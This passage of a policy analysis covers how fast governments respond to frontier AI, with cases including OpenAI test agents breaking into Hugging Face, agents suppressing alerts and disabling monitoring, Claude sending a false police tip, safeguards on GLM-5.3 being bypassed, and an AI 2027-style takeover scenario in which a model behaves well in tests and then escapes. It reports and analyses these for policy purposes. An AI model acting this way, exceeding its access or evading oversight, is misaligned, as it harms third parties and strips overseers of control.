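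Usage reports would explain which tasks the models do, how long they work without human guidance, and how much of their work on the training process an expert reviews. A detailed answer might reveal a valuable method, but a general one, such as "we use it to generate training data", reveals little that rivals do not already assume. Companies that review very little of this work may worry more about embarrassment. Regulators should not accept embarrassment as a reason to withhold the information, since a lack of review is one of the things they most need to know about.

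Safety mitigations are more sensitive because attackers or a misaligned model could use an exact description of a monitoring system to avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from the safeguards that catch violations. Companies could share the details of those safeguards with officials and trusted testers through secure channels.

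The governance category covers who can use the models, which uses the company forbids, and what it does after an incident. Disclosure could backfire here, because a company that must publish its failings may look less hard for them. It may also excuse its own rules by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones. Confidential reviews would reduce the incentive to overlook failings, but would also make it harder for the public to tell whether anything had improved.

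For companies that cannot report everything, the scheme gives priority to four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how far internal models differ from public ones in important abilities
- what safeguards the company uses
- how much of the work on training new models a human expert reviews, and how

Companies would report after any significant change and at least every 90 days. As with the Code of Practice, they would largely decide for themselves what was significant.

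Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than questions about the model's tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That order makes sense for judging how dangerous a model is, but officials trying to work out how far behind they are need the date of first internal use. Announcing the date early could alert rivals to an unreleased model, but a company could give it to regulators in confidence and publish it when the model is released. New York's office could require this under its power to make rules.

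## How long lawmakers and regulators take to respond

Even if officials knew the day a developer's staff began using a new model, they would need time to respond. This response time is easier to measure than how long a developer has exclusive use of a model, because governments publish the dates of their bills, votes and orders.

### Three responses, from proposal to result

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Negotiators took almost 32 months to reach a political agreement, and the Act came into force nearly eight months later, on 1 August 2024. Lawmakers had planned the remaining two years as a transition. The developers' duties began after the first year, and the Commission could not enforce them until the end of the second.

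Counting from 2021 is a little unfair to the EU. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models because it came 19 months before ChatGPT, and lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. Enforcement began about three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

On 7 February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. He signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, almost 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill.

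The US executive branch was much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and President Trump signed his order on 2 June. Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, 116 days after the announcement.

The US response was faster partly because it did less. It produced a voluntary procedure in 116 days, whereas the EU took five years to establish a power to fine companies. The US order needed no vote in Congress and does not oblige developers to take part. It also came with no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials were still discussing what to do next when the framework was ready, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

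Executive orders are also easy to cancel. Some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in an order President Biden signed in October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Officials presumably had to redo some of the work done under Biden's order.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, is one way to compare these intervals with the pace of AI. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate that the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days). The ranges in the table use the two ends of that interval. The last column counts only whole-number versions, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

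| Response | From | To | Days | Doublings at the latest rate | New generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 15 (12–19) | Five of Claude, two of GPT |
| California | SB 1047 introduced, 7 February 2024 | SB 53 in force, 1 January 2026 | 694 | 5.4 (4.4–6.7) | Two of Claude, one of GPT |
| US executive order | Mythos Preview announced, 7 April 2026 | Framework due, 1 August 2026 | 116 | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | One of Claude, none of GPT |

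The EU figure is too high because progress was slower in the early years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Using that rate until the end of 2023 and the faster rate afterwards gives about 12 doublings, which still means that models can complete tasks roughly 4,000 times as long.

Counting only whole version numbers, however, understates how often better models arrive. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, about nine new models would fit into California's interval and one or two into the American one.

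The figures for 2026 also assume that the trend continued after METR could no longer measure it well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The last model it lists is an early version of Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

A duty to report serious incidents can stay useful through many generations of models, so a doubling does not by itself make a law out of date. But a threshold based on computing power, or a set of hacking tasks that was hard in April, may need replacing within a year. Lawmakers who expect to take 23 months therefore have good reason to write general duties and let an agency set the numbers. The EU partly did this by letting the Commission change the Act's computing threshold without a new law.

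### The break-in at Hugging Face

These three cases show how long it takes to make rules. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how long it takes to respond to a particular event, including under existing rules.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
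| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 8 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports | 44 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 79 |
| 9 October | The European Commission describes its first formal requests to developers | 88 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | 144 |

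Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack the same day but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

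The agents reached five customer datasets but did not affect Hugging Face's other public models, datasets or applications. OpenAI shut down the prototype that was mainly responsible, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). The company had never intended to release that model, so a review before public release would have missed it.

OpenAI had begun working with METR and Redwood Research by 29 July. Three researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Outsiders had an independent account within about four weeks of METR's involvement becoming public, which is quick for an investigation that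 depended on the company's cooperation.

Governments took longer to respond. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. OpenAI voluntarily gave the office documents, as did Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

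In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Even then, the Commission would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October.

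California could act more easily because it could use general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state announced its investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of that month, and the state sued less than seven weeks later.

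The investigation may already have uncovered information that OpenAI had not published. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major developer had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

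No court has tested these allegations yet, and a judgment could take years. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the first outside organisations access to Astra on 3 September and released two more GPT-6 models on 22 September. All three were out before California served its subpoena.

### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

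In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The harm seems to have been slight, but the delay is worrying. Anthropic took longer to detect and report a single false tip than METR and OpenAI took to publish full reports on the Hugging Face attack. Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on sale for months, so unfamiliar capabilities did not cause the delay. Neither the police nor a regulator could have responded until someone noticed.

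### Where the time goes

**Noticing** an incident depends mostly on the developer or the victim. A legal deadline for reporting incidents helps only once a company knows about one, so it would not have helped in Philadelphia until Anthropic found the tip. A regulator with a standing right to inspect a developer's logs might find such cases sooner, if it had staff who knew what to look for. Incidents may also become harder to notice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

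Expertise does more to shorten the next step, **understanding** what happened or what a model can do. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon test should take about a day, but that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because of repairs and human checks. More trained reviewers would help, as would arranging access before an emergency.

**Agreeing** was the slowest step in both legislative cases, taking half of the EU's five years and about 20 of California's 23 months. Experts can settle some factual disputes, and Newsom's advisers may have made the second bill easier to sign. But much of the disagreement is about who should bear the costs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible costs if other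 countries did not follow. Better tests would not settle that question. Lawmakers can only save time by agreeing in advance that a particular finding will allow officials to act without a new political decision.

The US framework shows that drafting can be quick when a few agencies have a firm deadline, even if they must also decide which models to cover.

Regulators need time to **hire staff and develop tests** after a law takes effect. The same New York Times investigation found that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. The Act's scientific panel, which advises on general-purpose models, first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That was 113 days after the enforcement powers began. In Washington, the order set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws,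 but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it.

In a sign of progress, the AI Office briefed one of the Act's advisory bodies in November on recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such rapid changes, and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

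Standing powers make the most difference to enforcement. The US government was able to shut off Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch because it already had export controls to use. The order's weaknesses also show the danger of acting so quickly. An official can make a mistake within days, and the company may have little time to correct it.

Even if lawmakers had already agreed on rules, drafted them and hired staff, the fastest examples from 2026 suggest that the remaining steps would take at least about 39 days. OpenAI needed eight days to identify and announce its part in the attack, METR's report took about 28 days from when its work was announced, and the Fable order took three days. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its limited release. The 39-day estimate is crude because it combines three different kinds of case and assumes that each step starts immediately. But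 it suggests that even a well-prepared government would have to begin within days of first internal use to act before a release like that one.

### Whether AI's effects arrive more slowly than its models

A model's release date may be the wrong deadline for lawmakers and regulators. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a company has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work before a new model changes much, and a drug that AI helps to discover still has to go through clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they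 wrote that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

The argument changes the timing condition for harms that depend on wide adoption. A response is then in time if

**(date of outside access) + (assessment time) + (response time) ≤ (release date) + (time before the harm spreads).**

In the earlier invented example, the response was ready 32 days after the public release. That would be too late to stop a criminal who used the model on the first day, but early enough for a hospital that needed six months to buy the model, connect it to patient records and train its doctors. For harms from this kind of hospital use, even California's 23 months may be acceptable, and lawmakers could do damage by writing a rule before anyone knew how hospitals would use the model.

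Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions, and they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will speed up coding more than lawmaking, because reaching a political agreement is highly open-ended work. Developers would then save more time with their own tools than legislators would with AI.

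The summer's incidents are harder to fit into this argument. OpenAI's agents harmed another company within days, during a test that involved no customers and a model the public was never going to use. How slowly hospitals or law firms reorganise offers no protection against that. It also offers none when a developer uses an internal model to speed up its research, because only the developer has to change, and it has every reason to do so quickly.

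So the argument is strongest for harms that come from people relying on AI in their work, and weakest for harms that an internal model can cause directly. Officials could reasonably take years to respond to the first kind, provided they check how fast people are adopting AI. They need powers and staff in place to deal with the second kind before the model exists.

The Hugging Face case also partly supports Kapoor and colleagues, who call resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defence against AI risks. Hugging Face detected the agents, contained them and cancelled the stolen credentials before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved, and well before any regulator asked a question. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, and many organisations that a similar agent could reach have neither.

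## Giving defenders access first, and the time before others catch up

A developer whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws can keep it from the public and offer it first to the people who write and defend important software. They can then find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model, which helps protect organisations without strong security teams.

### The head start

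A simple subtraction gives the time that a limited release buys:

**head start = (date attackers get a similar capability) − (date defenders get access).**

It is long enough if

**head start ≥ (time to find flaws) + (time to fix them) + (time to install the fixes).**

Finding a flaw includes checking that it is real and reporting it to whoever maintains the software. Users mostly have to install the fix themselves, and those still running the old version remain unprotected.

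Defenders have until attackers first gain similar capabilities. This depends mainly on when other developers catch up, so the company that grants early access cannot set the deadline. Attackers could also gain them sooner by stealing the original model, buying access from an illegal reseller, or getting around the safeguards on a public version.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain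 critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch.

Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

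The model found flaws that had gone undetected despite years of scrutiny. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic reported in its first update that, by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering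 their results.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic did not say in its update how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. The information is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Its public dashboard of the results covers all its models and all levels of severity.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
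| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that went to them directly | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Almost seven months after the launch, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. By May, they had fixed 75 of 530 reported serious flaws, or 14%. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that the share being fixed has not risen.

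About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of Anthropic's findings. This is a harsh measure because the total includes every possible flaw Claude suggested, before anyone had checked it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

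Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of repairs in May. Many reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But maintainers, who are often volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, though that figure presumably counts only flaws already fixed, which leaves out the slowest.

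Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, a scanning product. At the time, it used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Having staff with the time and authority to change the code may therefore matter more than having the strongest model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The dashboard partly addresses this complaint. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a code calculated from the details, so anyone can later check that the company did not change them. But the codes don't help outsiders check what partners found and fixed in their own software.

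### Who was left out

Few of the first partners came from power, water, healthcare or communications. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from these industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

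Choosing partners by how many people rely on them makes sense when time is short, because one fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs the fix. But it does little for a small water company whose main weakness is an old control system or a badly configured network. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had about 200 partners after the expansion.

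Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the project's reported participants, though it does not give a source. Most governments had no such access. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that whoever draws up a list of approved organisations cannot predict who will be attacked next, and that for most countries open-weight models may be the only realistic basis for defence in the near term. Hugging Face, for example, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

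In August Anthropic began to let business customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 and receive suggested repairs, but they could not give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company was also building the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use, and offering $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. Tools like these seem a better way to reach small operators than adding them to a partner list, because the operators need no expertise in using the model and cannot easily misuse it.

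### OpenAI's defender programmes

OpenAI relied less on a fixed list of partners. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and its Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxed them for security workers whose identity and purpose it had checked. The company did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as quoted by CyberScoop.

Daybreak, which OpenAI announced in May, builds on Trusted Access. Turner (2026) explains in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* that Trusted Access mainly helps vetted users find and fix flaws, while Daybreak is also meant to help developers write secure software from the start. In June OpenAI added Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers turn security findings into fixes. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects had joined,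 including the Python programming language.

In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work, and Red offers specialised models for riskier research (Morris, *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*). CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI also recruited 16 security companies to use its models in their products. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, giving priority to defenders with few resources (Mboizi, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, 2026).

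Anthropic started with strict limits and later loosened them. By October, it also had three tiers of access that security teams could apply for. OpenAI's approach reached more defenders early, but it depended more on its public safeguards, because anyone who got around them would have much of what vetted users had. OpenAI does not appear to publish a running count of repairs like Anthropic's, so it is hard to tell which approach has made more software safer.

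### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models are a useful guide to when attackers will have a capability, because anyone can remove such a model's safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, because they had to beat the closed model in only 5% of simulated recalculations of the scores. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months.

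Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train them to do well on public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that too few people can test, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, about level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. The US centre, CAISI,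 also found that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the time to prepare seemed to be shrinking. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warned that it could not predict from these results how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

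### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 29 September it announced that such models "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is similarly strong at building complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

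Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, anyone could download the model from about 28 August.

| Defenders | Earliest access to a Mythos model | Time before GLM-5.3's release |
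|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April, or some weeks earlier | 143 days or more |
| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | At most 87 days |
| Business customers using Claude Security | 21 August | 7 days |
| Security teams that applied under the three-tier programme | 6 October | None |

By industry convention, researchers usually publish a flaw's details about 45 days after a fix becomes available, to give users time to install it. Adding Anthropic's average of two weeks for a repair gives 59 days. That left one of the first partners 84 days to find and report a flaw and a partner that joined in June at most 28, while business customers had too little time for the whole process.

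GLM-5.3 may not have been Mythos Preview's equal. Epoch's index puts the lag at six to seven months, and counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives late January to late February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. This implies that GLM-5.3 was somewhat weaker. Yet Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in one test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of its model, but the test supports its claim about this skill. If Epoch's broader measure is a better guide, and the lag has not changed, attackers would have got an equal model in October or November, and the first partners' head start would have been six or seven months rather than nearly five.

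### Published fixes can help attackers

More fixes do not always make users safer straight away. Open-source projects often publish the code of a fix before they send the update to users. During the time between, called the patch gap, a skilled attacker can study the code to work out what was wrong. Exploiting the patch gap used to take considerable expertise or access to a frontier model.

In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on all six Firefox versions they tested, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, although setting up and testing the whole experiment cost over $100,000. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed. The researchers told Mozilla about another flaw that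 the most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it.

Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, but an attacker who can read the fixed code may not need the report. Once a fix is public, a head start of several months can therefore shrink to a few days for that flaw. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then ship them quickly. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, which may still be too slow.

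Attackers can learn about a flaw from the update that fixes it, which is a particular problem for a programme like Glasswing that produces many fixes at once. A browser can update itself on most people's computers within days, but a hospital may have to test an update on its medical equipment first, and the equipment remains vulnerable until the update is installed.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

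On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI.

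The timing fits a head start that ran out. The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, and early October to early November is six to seven months after Glasswing launched. But a forecast with a range of several months would match many events by chance, and there are other explanations.

The British centre found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. Resold access to a closed model does not depend on how quickly open-weight models catch up. The centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Attackers may not have needed anything as strong as Mythos Preview, since older models with better tools might have been enough.

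There was also little direct evidence that attackers had used GLM-5.3. On 6 October, more than a month after its release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, Blanco reports. Investigators often take months to work out who carried out an attack and with which tools, so the lack of attributions does not show that the model is harmless. Reports can also increase because organisations are looking harder for AI-assisted attacks.

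Defenders' own work may have helped attackers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview, which gave attackers more fixes to study. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helped them.

The rise in attacks doesn't show that Glasswing failed either, since attacks might have been worse without it. Investigators could learn more by recording which model attackers used and whether the flaw already had a fix. If most victims had not installed an available fix, more time to find flaws would not have helped them much. Comparing software that partners had scanned with similar unscanned software would give a better idea of what the head start achieved.

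### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between an AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to make society more resilient. The first model with a new capability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it soon falls, and many more people can afford it. Permanently preventing the capability's spread would require increasingly intrusive controls on computers and the people who use them.

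If the buffer, the time before others catch up, is counted from first internal use, a defender's head start is the buffer minus the time that defender waited for access. For Mythos Preview, the buffer up to GLM-5.3's release was 185 days. The first partners waited 42 of those days for access, and the June partners waited at least 98. A company that keeps a dangerous capability secret reduces the time everyone else has to prepare, even if it never releases the model.

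*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, gives more detail on how to use the time before others catch up. It distinguishes adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread, from measures that change which capabilities exist or how far they spread. Society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage afterwards. To do so, it has to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

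Police can deter some attackers from targeting a hospital, repaired software can stop others, and backups can let doctors keep working if an attack succeeds. Glasswing has concentrated on defence, such as repairing software. Backups and practised emergency procedures get less attention, but they work even if defenders haven't found the flaw the attacker uses, and a small hospital can prepare them without access to a frontier model.

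A serious drawback of adaptation is that the burden falls mostly on people who did not create the risk, such as hospitals and volunteer maintainers. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security groups concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The subsidies from OpenAI and Anthropic help, but they mostly pay for use of the companies' own models, and much of what defenders lack is people with time to do the work.

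### Biology and other slow repairs

Software is one of the easier things to defend, because a developer can copy a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. A defence against a new disease takes much longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus and open-weight models caught up in four to seven months, vaccine developers would not know which virus to prepare for, and a programme that started when the capability appeared would finish too late.

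Attackers in biology are also slower, because they need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a model's advice before they can do harm. But that delay is hard to estimate, and it would shrink if models became better at teaching laboratory work.

A short head start would be more useful in biology if governments had already built defences that work against many threats. Companies that make DNA to order could check each order and customer for signs of danger. Monitoring of sewage and hospital patients could detect an outbreak early, and stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air would slow its spread until a vaccine was ready. These measures take years to put in place, but once they exist, defenders could use a few months of early access to a model for narrower work, such as testing whether it can help someone get a dangerous order past the DNA companies' checks, and improving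 the checks if it can.

As with new laws, agreeing on the response in advance would save time, and so would setting aside money for it. The early partners would also need to be different, because a browser's flaws are mostly for its maker to repair, while in biology the partners would include DNA manufacturers, public health laboratories and vaccine makers in many countries. They would need to know what the model makes easier, but few would need unrestricted access to it.

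## Whether to delay public release, internal use or neither

Holding back a model such as Mythos Preview gives defenders time to repair software, but its developer can keep using it in the meantime. If staff use it to build something stronger, the public may be further behind at the end of the delay than at the beginning. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in June 2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project (the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario), tentatively advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

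### Why a delay could backfire

The argument concerns a future model that can do AI research by itself.

1. A developer uses the model internally to build a more capable successor, while the public has access to neither.
2. The successor's goals depend largely on those of the model that built it. If that model was misaligned, or served only a few people, its successor probably will be too.
3. After one or more rounds, the company has a model that could take over the world if the company deployed it widely.
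4. A check before public release now comes too late. The model may behave well in tests until it is free, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, or escape. Competition will also push the company to release something so useful.

In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By the end of 2027, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, although humanity survives until 2030. *AI 2027* argues that people would have to intervene before those leaders start deferring to Agent-5.

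Delaying public release also has drawbacks. The public and officials understand less about what is coming, a few people have the strongest tools to themselves, and outside safety researchers have to study and work with weaker models. The author guesses that a limited release, like Project Glasswing, provides few of the benefits of a public one.

The argument that delay raises the risk of a takeover depends heavily on the premise that AI will do AI research with little human help. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August, which is well short of that, and people still supervised the work. For the models of 2026, the case against delay therefore rests more on public understanding and shared power than on the risk of a takeover.

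### Misuse, rivals and first steps

Public release gives everyone the model, including criminals. The author accepts that delay reduces misuse in the near term, but thinks its medium-term effect is unclear and its long-term effect is probably harmful. Regular releases show people what the risks are and let more defenders prepare. The balance may differ by field. Attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology than in computing, but having models refuse dangerous requests also hinders defenders less in biology.

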